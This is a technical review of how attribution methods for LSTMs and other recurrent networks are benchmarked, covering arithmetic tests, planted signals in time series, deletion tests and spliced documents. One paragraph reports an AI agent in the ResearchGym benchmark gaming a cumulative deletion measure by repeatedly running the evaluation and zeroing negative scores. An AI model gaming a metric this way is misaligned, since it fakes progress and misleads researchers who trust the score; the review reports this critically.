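A correlation can be perfect even if every score is ten times too large, so Arras and colleagues also compared the sum of the two scores with the network's output. On subtraction, the mean squared difference was 0.0006 for gradient × input, 0.0008 for signal-take-all, and 0.04 to 0.05 for every other method. Scoring both numbers zero would have given about 0.042.

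The equal-halves rule probably did worse on the earlier number because of the forget gate. To reach a stored number, relevance passes back through one forget-gate product for every later step, and the gate takes half each time. After six steps, only 1/64 remains on the direct path. The gates pass the rest to their own inputs and biases, including inputs at steps that should receive nothing.

Gradient × input was almost certain to pass this test. A network that subtracts accurately has a slope close to 1 for the earlier number, −1 for the later one and 0 for the rest. Multiplying these slopes by the inputs gives the expected scores, whatever happens inside the network. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well gradient × input handles saturation or interactions between inputs. Passing is more informative for signal-take-all, because LRP scores depend on how the network computes its output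 as well as on the output.

### Why subtraction is harder

Because addition does not depend on order, a network can solve it by adding up the first components, just as a simple text classifier can add up word scores without regard to grammar. But subtraction depends on order, since 0.9 followed by 0.5 gives 0.4, while 0.5 followed by 0.9 gives −0.4. The LSTM has to store whether one of the two numbers has already arrived and treat the next one differently. It does this through its gates and recurrent connections, so the explanation method has to account for them too.

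Arras and colleagues think that occlusion fails because the network was trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers and becomes unreliable when one is missing. This can't be the whole explanation, because about three quarters of the total occlusion score fell on the other steps, and occluding one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place.

Part of the failure may come from replacing an occluded step's vector with (0, 0), which never occurs in training because every step contains one nonzero number. In the addition task, the numbers lie on both sides of zero, so (0, 0) falls between familiar inputs and a smooth network will probably produce a reasonable output for it. In the subtraction task, all the numbers are at least 0.5, so (0, 0) lies outside the range the network was trained on. The tasks therefore differ in more than order, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference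 contributed to the failure.

Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates cause contextual decomposition's poor results. The method splits a gate's value by averaging the effect of adding one contribution before and after the other. If one number contributes 6 to a gate's weighted sum and the rest of the sequence contributes −12, the sum is −6 and the gate is almost closed, with a value of about 0.002. Adding the 6 first raises the sigmoid from 0.5 to nearly 1, while adding it last raises it from almost 0 to 0.002. The average is about 0.25, so the method assigns the number a contribution more than 100 times the gate's actual value. Large negative terms elsewhere restore the correct total, but the individual scores are meaningless. The results also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points in the correlation with the earlier number.

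### One memory cell and many

Signal-take-all does worse on these tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells, though Arras and colleagues do not report how much worse. This is a serious limitation because the film-review network in the same work has 60 hidden units in each direction.

The gates may be the cause, because a gate can easily represent a positive number. If the cell input stays at 1 for every number, and the input gate opens further for larger numbers, their product still grows with the number. Signal-take-all would pass all of the product's relevance to the constant cell input, and from there mostly to its bias, so the number would get almost none. According to Arras and colleagues, the cell input has to process the numbers when there is only one cell. The minimal test therefore favours signal-take-all, because the signals carry the values and the gates mainly control what the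 cell stores.

The ranking reversed in the Moneybag game. The equal-halves rule, which failed both arithmetic tests, detected the Moneybag, but signal-take-all did not. Arras and colleagues consider passing the arithmetic tests necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. The Moneybag result suggests that it isn't even necessary, because a product rule can fail on one network and be the better choice for another that uses its gates differently.

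### Finding the zeros among handwritten digits

In 2018, Yang, Tresp and colleagues had already tested LRP on longer sequences with much larger inputs, in *Explaining Therapy Predictions with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks*. They wanted to check their software before using it to explain treatment recommendations for breast cancer patients. Each sequence contained 1 to 32 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and an LSTM had to decide whether any of them was a zero. They trained it on 10,000 sequences and tested it on another 1,000. For products they used signal-take-all, which they derived by treating each gate as a connection weight. They added up the relevance of all the pixels in each image.

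The LSTM classified 97.2% of the sequences correctly. The relevance scores reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.987, so a randomly chosen zero outscored a randomly chosen nonzero digit from the same sequence about 98.7% of the time. Random scores would reach 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure when the correct positions are rare, was 0.935. Both areas are averages over five repetitions with different random seeds.

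This success on sequences of up to 32 steps shows that signal-take-all can work beyond a single memory cell and a linear task. But Yang and colleagues tested only LRP, so their experiment doesn't show whether occlusion or a gradient would have found the zeros equally well. The measure also needs at least one zero in the sequence, so it can't be used to evaluate an explanation of why the network found none.

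An example from Yang and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell the network's errors from LRP's. LRP gave high relevance to a 6 that looked very much like a 0. Yang and colleagues believe the network mistook it for a 0. If so, the heatmap explained the network correctly, but the evaluation counted it as an LRP error.

Arras and colleagues note that the digit experiment treats relevance as a yes-or-no property. If a sequence contains two zeros, scores of 10 and 1 count as equally correct as scores of 5 and 5, provided that all other digits score lower. This tolerance is hard to avoid because the rule of the task does not determine how the two zeros should share the relevance. Either zero is enough for a positive answer, so removing one need not change the output.

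### Planted signals in time series

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) report the most discouraging results in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They created 70 data sets by combining ten layouts of the signal with seven kinds of random background. Each sample had 50 features over 50 time steps. In most layouts, they added 1 to the values inside a chosen block for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so they knew which values were informative. The block could be large or small, fixed or moving. In some data sets it covered most features for a few steps, and in others a few features for most steps.

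The experiments used four kinds of network: an LSTM, an LSTM with attention over its inputs, a temporal convolutional network (which slides learned filters along a series) and a Transformer. The reported results cover only networks with more than 95% accuracy. The ten explanation methods included the plain gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and approximations of Shapley values, but not LRP.

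To evaluate the scores, Ismail and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring values with fresh draws from the random background and measured the fall in accuracy. Since they had generated the background themselves, the altered samples did not contain the unnatural zeros that make occlusion hard to interpret. They also computed two measures from the known block:

- Precision is the share of the high scores, weighted by their size, that falls on informative values.
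- Recall is the share of the total score on informative values that belongs to those the method ranked highly.

Removing the values that a method ranked highest lowered the LSTM's accuracy about as fast as removing values at random. The type of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of method did. The methods often found the right time steps, but within those steps they gave high scores to nearly every feature, informative or not. A steep fall in accuracy did not guarantee a good explanation, because the methods that produced the steepest falls often had the lowest precision and recall.

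Their published table covers only the temporal convolutional network. It gives the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 1 would be perfect:

| Method | Fixed block | Moving block |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with temporal rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input, and DeepSHAP combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. As a remedy, Ismail and colleagues proposed temporal rescaling, which measures the importance of time steps before that of features. It blanks out each time step in turn and records how much all the scores change. For the steps with large changes, it then does the same with each feature and multiplies the two results. The heatmaps improved for most methods, though even with rescaling the gradient's score was still far from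 1. A full analysis of one sample takes up to 2,550 score calculations instead of one, while a variant that treats steps and features independently needs only 100.

Ismail and colleagues call the exact mathematical cause of the confusion between features an open question. Weight sharing may explain part of it. In a simple recurrent network, the gradient for the features at step $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = W^\top g_t$$

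where $g_t$ is the gradient at the weighted sums of that step and $W$ is the same matrix at every step. If the block moves between features, each feature is informative in some samples, so $W$ has to give weight to all of them. A large $g_t$ then tends to produce large gradients for every feature at that step. This does not account for the poor results with a fixed block, where the network could learn to ignore the uninformative features altogether.

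### Why the benchmark and the arithmetic disagree

Gradient × input passed both arithmetic tests, whereas the plain gradient of an LSTM, not multiplied by the input, did little better than chance in the benchmark. These results conflict much less than they seem to, partly because they come from different methods. Arras and colleagues found that the squared gradient performed poorly on arithmetic too. Occlusion failed both on subtraction and in the benchmark.

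The tasks also place different demands on memory. An LSTM has to preserve the earlier of two numbers almost exactly to output their difference, so the gradient of the output with respect to that number cannot vanish. But it can lose most of its input and still correctly classify a sample with a large block.

The network needs very little of the block. The large blocks contain more than 875 informative values, but with a background of standard normal noise and a shift of 1 up or down, the average of three informative values has the correct sign about 96% of the time. A network could therefore pass the 95% accuracy threshold using three values. An accurate heatmap would then highlight only those three, so its recall would be low even though it described the network correctly. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need all the informative features, which is why they combined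 the known positions with the removal test. Low precision is stronger evidence that a heatmap is wrong, although a network may also pick up some accidental patterns in the noise.

Because of these differences, neither result refutes the other. The arithmetic tests show that two methods can recover exact contributions from a tiny LSTM that has to use its inputs precisely, while the benchmark shows that common methods can fail on larger networks with many redundant inputs. Since Ismail and colleagues did not test LRP, it remains open whether its signal-take-all rule would have done better on their LSTMs.

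More recent work has tried to make such tests simpler and easier to compare. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) plants a single pattern at a random position in each single-variable series, so that a classifier cannot rely on position alone. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, observes that researchers have been writing a new data generator for each study, and offers a package that creates the series, records where the pattern lies and computes the usual measures. A shared package makes results comparable, but a network may still use only part of a planted pattern.

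### Reference answers from known equations

The block and digit tests establish which positions matter but not how much each one matters, and the arithmetic tests provide correct amounts only for a linear task. In August 2026, Higgs and colleagues derived numerical reference answers for a nonlinear system, Lorenz-63. Their network is feed-forward, with three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU neurons, and has no memory or gates. It predicts the system's three variables 0.25 time units ahead, and its predictions accounted for 99.99% of the variance on test data.

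Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could compute how the true future state responds to a small change in the present state without using the network. Let $J_{oi}$ be the derivative of the future value of variable $o$ with respect to the present value of variable $i$. They built a separate reference for each family of methods by putting $J$ in place of the network's gradient:

$$\text{sensitivity: } J_{oi}(x) \qquad \text{gradient × input and LRP: } x_i\,J_{oi}(x)$$

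$$\text{integrated gradients and Shapley values: } (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 J_{oi}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The simplest of the Lorenz equations shows how far these references can differ. It states that the variable $x$ changes at a rate of $10(y - x)$. Over a very short time of 0.01, the new value is therefore about $0.9x + 0.1y$. If $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 9, the new value is 1.8, and the references are:

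| Reference | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Contribution relative to zero | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Contribution relative to a baseline of $x = 0$, $y = 5$ | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Sensitivity gives $x$ a score nine times that of $y$, although their contributions relative to zero are equal. The scores in the last row add up to 1.3, which is 1.8 minus the baseline's output of 0.5.

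Higgs and colleagues compared seven methods with these references at 500 points of the system. Each family of methods agreed best with its own reference. Excluding the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference. Their correlation with a reference meant for another family was only 0.19 to 0.33. The signs of the scores distinguished less clearly between references, with 90 to 100% agreement for the matching reference and 65 to 76% for another.

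The choice of LRP rule also mattered. Signed scores from the epsilon-rule had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input, compared with 0.68 when the penultimate layer used the alpha-beta rule instead. The alpha-beta rule discards negative contributions, which affect a forecast of a continuous quantity as much as positive ones do.

These references describe the Lorenz system, not the network, so a mismatch can again come from the explanation method or from the network. Backpropagation gives the network's exact gradient, so any difference between the sensitivity and $J$ must come from what the network has learned. For LRP, the propagation rule and the network's errors can both contribute.

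The network's gradients were least accurate where its forecasts were best. This also weakens a common assumption behind synthetic tests, that a strange heatmap from an accurate network must come from a flaw in the explanation method.

The study also cannot show which relevance method suits an LSTM, because it evaluates LRP against a reference with the same form as gradient × input. The epsilon-rule and gradient × input differ in an LSTM, so this reference would be biased towards gradient × input by construction.

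### Whether one correct explanation exists

Higgs and colleagues conclude that no single true explanation exists, and that each of their references is a ground truth only for the family it matches. The arithmetic tests support this view. When 0.5 is subtracted from 0.9, the correct derivatives are 1 and −1, and both squares are 1. These values are the same for every pair of numbers, so they cannot correlate with the numbers. Arras and colleagues left the squared gradient out of their table because it performed so poorly, but they tested it for something it was not designed to measure. Signal-take-all would have failed a test for the correct derivatives, since it gives 0.9 and −0.5.

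Even contributions have more than one correct value, because they depend on the baseline. Relative to zero, the numbers 0.9 and 0.5 contribute 0.9 and −0.5 to the difference. Relative to 0.75, the average number in the subtraction task, they contribute 0.15 and 0.25. Both pairs add up to 0.4. The 0.5 lowers the output relative to the zero baseline but raises it relative to the average, because subtracting 0.5 leaves more than subtracting 0.75. Either pair would pass the tests of Arras and colleagues, since shifting every score by a constant does not change a correlation.

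Once the user has chosen a baseline, there is only one sensible way to divide a linear function's output among its inputs, so a test can check the exact amounts. When inputs interact, as they do in a product or when either of two zeros is enough to determine the output, the user must also choose how to share their joint effect. With Shapley values, each input's share is its average effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Another convention can give different amounts that also add up to the output, so comparing them with Shapley values would measure the difference between the two conventions as well as any error.

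## Selectivity, tested by deleting or planting evidence in real data

A deletion test removes words from the input and runs the network again. It measures selectivity, which is how well the scores identify the inputs whose removal changes the prediction most. Other tests plant evidence at a known place in real text and check whether the highest score falls there. Neither kind of test requires the correct scores, so researchers can apply both to networks and data of realistic size.

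### Deleting words from film reviews

The deletion test for text works in two directions:

- From sentences that the network classifies correctly, delete the words with the highest scores first. Accuracy starts at 100%, and a selective method makes it fall quickly.
- From sentences that the network misclassifies, delete the words with the lowest scores first. Accuracy starts at 0%, and a selective method makes it rise quickly, because the lowest scores should mark evidence against the true class.

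In both directions the target class is the true class, and the scores come from the complete sentence.

In 2017, Arras and colleagues ran this test on their bidirectional LSTM for film reviews, which has a test accuracy of 46.3% on five classes and 82.9% on positive versus negative. They took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and deleted up to five words from each by setting their embeddings to zero. Deleting words by their LRP scores, with the signal-take-all rule at the gates, changed the accuracy faster than deleting them by squared gradients or at random, both when the deletions lowered accuracy and when they raised it. A variant of LRP that returns the biases' share of the relevance to the inputs, which makes conservation exact, did slightly worse than the ordinary version.

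In 2019, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with more methods and up to three deletions per sentence. This time they removed the words and joined the rest, though setting the word embeddings to zero instead gave similar results. They averaged the changes in accuracy and rescaled them so that random deletion scores 0 and occlusion based on probabilities scores 100.

| Method | Highest first, correctly classified sentences | Lowest first, misclassified sentences |
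|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 0 | 0 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute-value | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal halves | −3 | 3 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Occlusion, score difference | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, probability difference | 100 | 100 |

The standard deviations were below 16 points in the left column and below 5 in the right, so the four best methods on correctly classified sentences are too close to rank. The gap between signal-take-all and the other three product rules is too large to be noise.

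Squared gradients did worse than random deletion on misclassified sentences because they have no sign. Suppose the true class is "very positive", and the squared gradient of its score is 0.01 for "the", 4 for "dull" and 5 for "charming". Deleting the lowest-scored word removes "the", which barely changes the class score. Random deletion has a one-in-three chance of removing "dull", the word that lowered the score. On correctly classified sentences, squared gradients do find words that affect the score, but some of those words oppose the correct class, and deleting them raises its score.

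The two versions of occlusion differ so much on misclassified sentences because a prediction also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose the true class has a score of 1 and another class has 2. Deleting one word would raise the true class to 1.5, while deleting a second word instead would lower the other class to 0. Only the second deletion corrects the prediction. Score differences for the true class rank the first word higher, whereas probability differences rank the second higher. LRP also explains the score of a single class, so its result of 49 is best compared with the 50 for score-based occlusion.

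The ranking only partly matches the results of the arithmetic tests. Signal-take-all did well on both arithmetic and film reviews, even though the film-review network has many memory cells, which had weakened the rule on arithmetic. Gradient × input passed both arithmetic tests but was clearly less selective on film reviews. Contextual decomposition failed at subtraction but came close to the top on film reviews. So a method can find influential words in a sentence even if it doesn't recover exact amounts in a task that depends on order.

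### Documents spliced from several sources

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, object that deleting words leaves ungrammatical sentences. They instead split the test documents into sentences, shuffle the sentences, and join them ten at a time into hybrid documents. The network classifies each hybrid, and an explanation method scores a hit if its highest-scored word comes from a document in the predicted class. For example, if the network assigns a hybrid to the Middle East politics newsgroup, the top word should come from a post in that group, not one about electronics.

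They used posts from 20 newsgroups, each treated as a class, and Yelp reviews in two classes. On each collection they trained a bidirectional LSTM, a bidirectional GRU, a convolutional network, and two quasi-recurrent networks, which compute most of their values by convolution and combine them over time through gates. They discarded hybrids whose predicted class did not match the class of any of the ten sentences, which removed 14–20% of the newsgroup hybrids and almost none of the Yelp ones.

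Their other test uses unaltered sentences. A network reads a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the answer depends on "link", not the distracting noun "editor". When the network predicts correctly, an explanation method counts as correct if it gives the subject the highest score. The test uses one-directional networks with 50 hidden units and about 1.4 million correctly predicted sentences.

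The table gives the percentage of hits for the GRU and the LSTM. LRP and DeepLIFT treat the gates as fixed weights, as signal-take-all does.

| Method | Yelp, GRU | Yelp, LSTM | Newsgroups, GRU | Newsgroups, LSTM | Subject, GRU | Subject, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 61 | 67 | 45 | 25 | 48 | 63 |
| Gradient × input | 88 | 81 | 79 | 59 | 81 | 73 |
| Integrated gradients | 84 | 85 | 81 | 60 | 90 | 78 |
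| Occlusion, one word | 80 | 74 | 78 | 60 | 91 | 86 |
| Cell decomposition | 79 | 92 | 75 | 77 | 84 | 86 |
| LRP | 92 | 91 | 82 | 79 | 90 | 86 |
| DeepLIFT | 91 | 94 | 82 | 78 | 91 | 85 |
| LIMSSE | 94 | 93 | 85 | 83 | 62 | 67 |
| Random word | 69 | 70 | 20 | 22 | 27 | 27 |

Cell decomposition, a forerunner of contextual decomposition, measures how much of each step's cell state remains at the final step. LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced in the same work, draws 3,000 substrings of one to six words from the text, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the words present. In the version in the table, that output is the prediction score.

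LRP was within one point of the best method at finding the subject in all four recurrent and quasi-recurrent networks. On spliced documents, it was never the sole best method. LIMSSE beat it by one to four points on newsgroup posts across the recurrent and quasi-recurrent networks, and by nine points on Yelp reviews with the quasi-recurrent LSTM (93 against 84). Poerner and colleagues suspect that LRP struggled on some Yelp networks because it explains the score of one class. With only two classes, a network can represent evidence for one by lowering the score of the other.

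LIMSSE loses its lead in the subject test because its substrings are too short to connect a distant subject with its verb. For the GRU, it found the subject less often than a baseline that always picks the word just before the verb and is right 66% of the time. Cell decomposition follows only the additive path through the memory, and Poerner and colleagues advise against it for that reason, despite its good results on the LSTM.

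The networks predicted the wrong verb form for about 20,000 sentences. For these, a method scored a hit if the word it ranked highest was a noun with the grammatical number that the network had wrongly predicted. On the LSTM, LRP scored 52%, behind cell decomposition at 57% and LIMSSE at 55%. Choosing a word at random would have scored 12%.

The comparison also included 188 newsgroup posts in which people had marked the relevant words. With the LSTM, LRP's top word was among the marked ones in 74% of the correctly classified posts, compared with 14% for gradient × input and 21% for integrated gradients. With the GRU, gradient × input reached 80%. Poerner and colleagues blamed saturation for gradient × input's failure on the LSTM and had expected integrated gradients to fix it. They suggest that 50 points along the path may have been too few. But human markings are a doubtful standard. The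 surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network has probably learned to treat it as a sign of electronics. LRP highlighted the name, which the human annotator had not marked.

The spliced documents also have an imperfect answer key. A positive review can contain a negative sentence and nearly always contains neutral ones. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb, though it is not a noun. Poerner and colleagues argue that these errors lower the hit rates but leave comparisons between methods valid, which is plausible if the errors do not favour one method. A more serious limit is that the test counts only the top-scoring word. A method could score a hit with that word even if it scattered its other scores at random, and the test ignores negative scores. Baer's package for synthetic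 time series includes the same single-point check, but it also measures the share of the total score that falls inside the planted region, which would reveal this scatter.

### What a deletion test rewards

Occlusion scores a word by deleting it and measuring how far the output falls, and the deletion test measures the same thing. For a single deletion, ranking words by probability-based occlusion is therefore close to the best possible strategy, even if occlusion is a poor explanation. For this reason, Arras and colleagues used it as a reference for judging the other methods. The strong results of LRP and contextual decomposition are more informative, because neither method computes its scores by deleting words.

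Occlusion is no longer an upper limit when several inputs are deleted. For example, a model that computes $\tanh(x_1 + x_2) + 0.1\,x_3$ from the inputs 4, 4 and 1 outputs about 1.1. Because the tanh is saturated, as in the earlier example, occlusion gives the first two inputs only 0.0007 each and the third 0.1. LRP gives the three inputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Inputs deleted | Fall in output, occlusion's order | Fall in output, LRP's order |
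|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Occlusion performs best if the test stops after one deletion, but LRP performs best if it stops after two. If a study reports results for only one number of deletions, readers cannot tell whether the ranking depends on that number.

When deleting a word breaks a sentence, a change in the prediction may reflect the missing evidence or the odd grammar. For example, deleting "fails" from "it never fails to engage us" leaves "it never to engage us". Comparing with random deletion helps, since that breaks sentences too. But losing a verb usually does more damage than losing an article, so a method that happened to favour verbs could gain an advantage. The subject test gives some idea of the size of the problem. For the LSTM, omitting single words found the subject 79% of the time, compared with 86% for replacing them with zeros. Poerner and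 colleagues attribute this difference to omission interfering with the syntax.

In 2017, Ancona and colleagues ran a deletion experiment on a two-class sentiment LSTM, and their results contradict those from the film reviews. Gradient × input and occlusion were among the best methods, while LRP and DeepLIFT did worse. But the experiment used ordinary backpropagation at the gates, so its results apply to a different product rule. Together with the low scores of the other three rules in the 2019 comparison, this suggests that the choice of product rule matters more for an LSTM than the choice between LRP and another family of methods.

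### What takes the place of a deleted value

Words can be deleted from a sentence, but deleting a reading from a sensor record shifts every later reading, so researchers replace readings instead. The replacement values also give the network information. Suppose a network classifies machine records as "running" or "switched off", and switched-off machines read close to zero. Replacing the most important readings of a running machine with zeros will soon change the prediction. Doing the same to a switched-off machine will never change it, even if the heatmap is perfect.

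Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found such effects on four public data sets. They used two convolutional classifiers, so the size of the effect in recurrent networks is unknown, but the cause does not depend on the architecture. They measured the average gap between two curves of class probability, one as the least important values are replaced and the other as the most important values are replaced. The measure ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The replacement strategies that looked most effective overall often showed the largest differences between classes.

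An average can hide these differences. If a method scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other, its mean is 0.5, which looks respectable. Baer and colleagues propose subtracting half the difference between the classes, which here reduces the result to 0. The penalized score still does not show why the classes differ, because a low score on one class may come from bad explanations or from a replacement value that resembles that class.

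The choice of replacement also changes the size of the effect. In *Delta-XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) explained an LSTM that monitors intensive-care patients, and removed the same high-scoring values in three ways. They used the error of a model trained to generate realistic records to measure how unnatural the altered records were.

| Replacement | Total change in prediction (thousandths) | How unnatural the record becomes |
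|---|---|---|
| Zero | 28.1 | 0.840 |
| Average value | 14.9 | 0.222 |
| Last earlier value, carried forward | 13.0 | 0.093 |

The explanation and the network were the same in all three rows, yet using a less artificial replacement than zeros removed more than half of the effect. Kim and colleagues carried the last value forward. This alters the data less, but it has its own bias. If a patient's blood pressure has been constant for hours, the replacement equals the original, and the test cannot detect that the network used it.

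Researchers have not settled on a standard deletion test. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) contrasts two common measures. One ranks values by the absolute size of their scores and replaces them with values from a series of the opposite class. The other ignores values with negative scores and draws replacements from a chosen distribution. *GRAIL* (2026), which studies a convolutional classifier, reports every result under two kinds of removal, inserting neutral values and generating realistic substitutes. Reporting both at least shows readers when a ranking depends on the kind of removal.

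*TimeSliver* (2026) instead retrains the network on series that contain only the selected time points. This avoids testing the network on unfamiliar inputs, but the retrained network is not the one the heatmap explained. If two sensors carry the same information and the original network used only one, a retrained network can do equally well with the other. Retraining therefore measures how much information the selected points hold about the class, rather than how much the original network relied on them.

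### Positive and negative evidence that cancels

Many time-series tests remove all the high-scoring values at once and compare the prediction before and after. Jang and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can underrate a method that finds both positive and negative evidence. Suppose four values contribute 3, −3, 1 and 1 to a score of 2, and the test removes the two that a method ranks highest. If the method ranks them correctly by size, the test removes 3 and −3, and the score remains 2. A worse method that ranks the two small values highest lowers the score to 0, so it gets the better test result.

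Their remedy is the cumulative test described earlier, which removes the values one at a time and adds up the absolute changes. The correct ranking then earns 3 + 3 = 6 and the worse one 1 + 1 = 2. They compared the two ways of testing on their GRU for hospital deaths:

| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing 10% of values at once (lower is better) | Total change over 50 single removals (higher is better) |
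|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, sorted with sign | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Integrated gradients, sorted by absolute size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

ContraLSP and Extrmask learn which values to mask, TimeX++ trains a second model to imitate the first, and TIMING is Jang and colleagues' variant of integrated gradients. The two rows for integrated gradients are the most informative because they use the same scores in a different order. Integrated gradients leads the simultaneous test by a wide margin when the scores are sorted with their signs, so that all the removed values push the model's output in the same direction. When the scores are sorted by absolute size, it does worse than Extrmask in the simultaneous test but better in the cumulative test.

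Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a method can inflate its cumulative score by alternating between positive and negative values. With two classes, a probability that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 adds 0.8 for each class, or 1.6 in total, however many removals it takes. If the probability swings up and down, the total has no such limit. The measure therefore gives changes that cancel out the same weight as changes that alter the final prediction, which makes it suitable for finding every influential value but not for finding what decided the outcome.

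An AI agent has since exploited the measure. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents the tasks behind published papers, included this task, the only one on which an agent beat the published solution. The agent ran the evaluation 13 times in nine and a half hours, using each result to guide its next attempt. One change set all negative scores to zero, which the analysis of the run describes as optimising directly for the measure. A higher total obtained this way is weak evidence of a better explanation, especially since the new scores can no longer mark evidence against the prediction.

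The cumulative test also ranks methods differently from a synthetic task in which the informative feature switches over time. On the synthetic task, ContraLSP and Extrmask located the informative values best, with precision scores of 0.970 and 0.978 against 0.918 for integrated gradients. In the cumulative test, integrated gradients scored higher than both, with 0.196 against 0.158 and 0.174. Jang and colleagues put more weight on the cumulative result because a network may not use the values that generated the data. That is a sound objection to the synthetic ranking, but it doesn't show that the cumulative ranking is correct.

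### Whether the rankings hold

Jang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues happen to have tested the same 14 methods on records from the same intensive-care database, which allows a direct comparison. Kim and colleagues used an LSTM that warns of a patient's deterioration, and explained the change in its prediction from one time step to the next. To do this they defined a new function, the present prediction minus the previous one, and applied each method to that. They also removed the lowest-scored values in a separate test, where a small change is better. The table gives the rank of seven methods among the 14:

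| Method | GRU, 20% removed at once | GRU, highest removed one at a time | LSTM, highest removed one at a time | LSTM, lowest removed one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 1 | 14 | 10 | 11 |
| Extrmask | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 (tied) | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepLIFT | 3 (tied) | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| TimeX | 3 (tied) | 8 | 2 | 13 |
| TIMING | 7 (tied) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| WinIT | 12 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

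On the same GRU, ContraLSP drops from first to last when the values are removed one at a time. WinIT, which measures how removing a value affects predictions over a window of time, rises from eleventh to first between the two cumulative tests. This rise has several possible causes, because the studies differ in the network, the quantity explained and the replacement value (zeros for the GRU, the most recent earlier value for the LSTM). Some ranks also reflect very small differences. On the LSTM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and three other methods all score between 0.0131 and 0.0137. Of the seven methods, only Extrmask stays in the top four in every test.

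Kim and colleagues' own method, SWING, beat all 14 on the LSTM in both directions, with 23.9 thousandths for the highest-scored values against 19.6 for WinIT. SWING is a form of integrated gradients whose path starts from the patient's recent past instead of from zeros and moves through the records observed in between, so the points on the path look more like real data. But the test's replacement values also come from the recent past, which may favour SWING in the way that deletion favours occlusion.

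They also checked whether larger scores go with larger changes in the prediction. The correlation was 0.40 for SWING, 0.17 for integrated gradients and at most 0.28 for any of the 14 existing methods. Removing a value that scores twice as high as another on these heatmaps therefore may not change the prediction by anywhere near twice as much.

*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent benchmark with LSTMs. It uses networks trained to predict how many more flights a jet engine will last from its last 30 cycles of sensor readings. Nguyen and colleagues set to zero the 20% of readings that each explanation method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction moved. On engines with a single operating condition, it moved by 35.8 cycles for integrated gradients and 35.3 for occlusion. On two data sets with six operating conditions, it moved by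 41.5 and 35.1 cycles for integrated gradients, and by 60.8 and 51.6 for occlusion.

These numbers come from 40 engines in the first comparison and 20 in each of the others. Occlusion also had its usual advantage, since it scores readings by setting short stretches of a sensor's data to zero. After normalisation, zero is the average over all six operating conditions and may not match any of them, so part of the larger movement could come from inputs that no engine produces. Nguyen and colleagues also removed the readings together, so positive and negative evidence could cancel.

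Their most useful result came from training a second LSTM on the same data from a different random starting point and comparing the two networks' heatmaps on the same engines. The rank correlation between the networks was 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion, whereas adding a little noise to one network's inputs left its rankings almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.98. The two networks may rely on different sensors, in which case both heatmaps could be right. Either way, the disagreement is a problem for an engineer who wants to know which part of the engine is wearing out.

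None of these three benchmarks tested LRP. The most similar method they tested was DeepLIFT, which nearly matched LRP in Poerner and colleagues' tests when both used signal-take-all. On the GRU, DeepLIFT's cumulative result was less than half that of integrated gradients (0.142 against 0.342), while on the LSTM the two were almost equal. It is unknown how LRP with signal-take-all would rank on these time series, and the evidence for its selectivity in recurrent networks still comes mainly from the text experiments of 2017 to 2019.

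## What a user can read from a heatmap

Deletion tests measure a method's average performance over many inputs, but a user usually looks at the heatmap of a single input. The meaning of its colours depends on the explanation method, the target class and how the software turns scores into colours.

### Sign, size and colour

| Method | Positive score | Negative score | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
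| Squared gradient | Small changes to the input move the prediction score, up or down | Impossible | Squared length of the gradient |
| Gradient × input | To a first approximation, the input's present value raises the prediction score | It lowers the prediction score | No fixed total |
| Occlusion | The prediction score is higher with the input than with zero in its place | The prediction score is lower | No fixed total |
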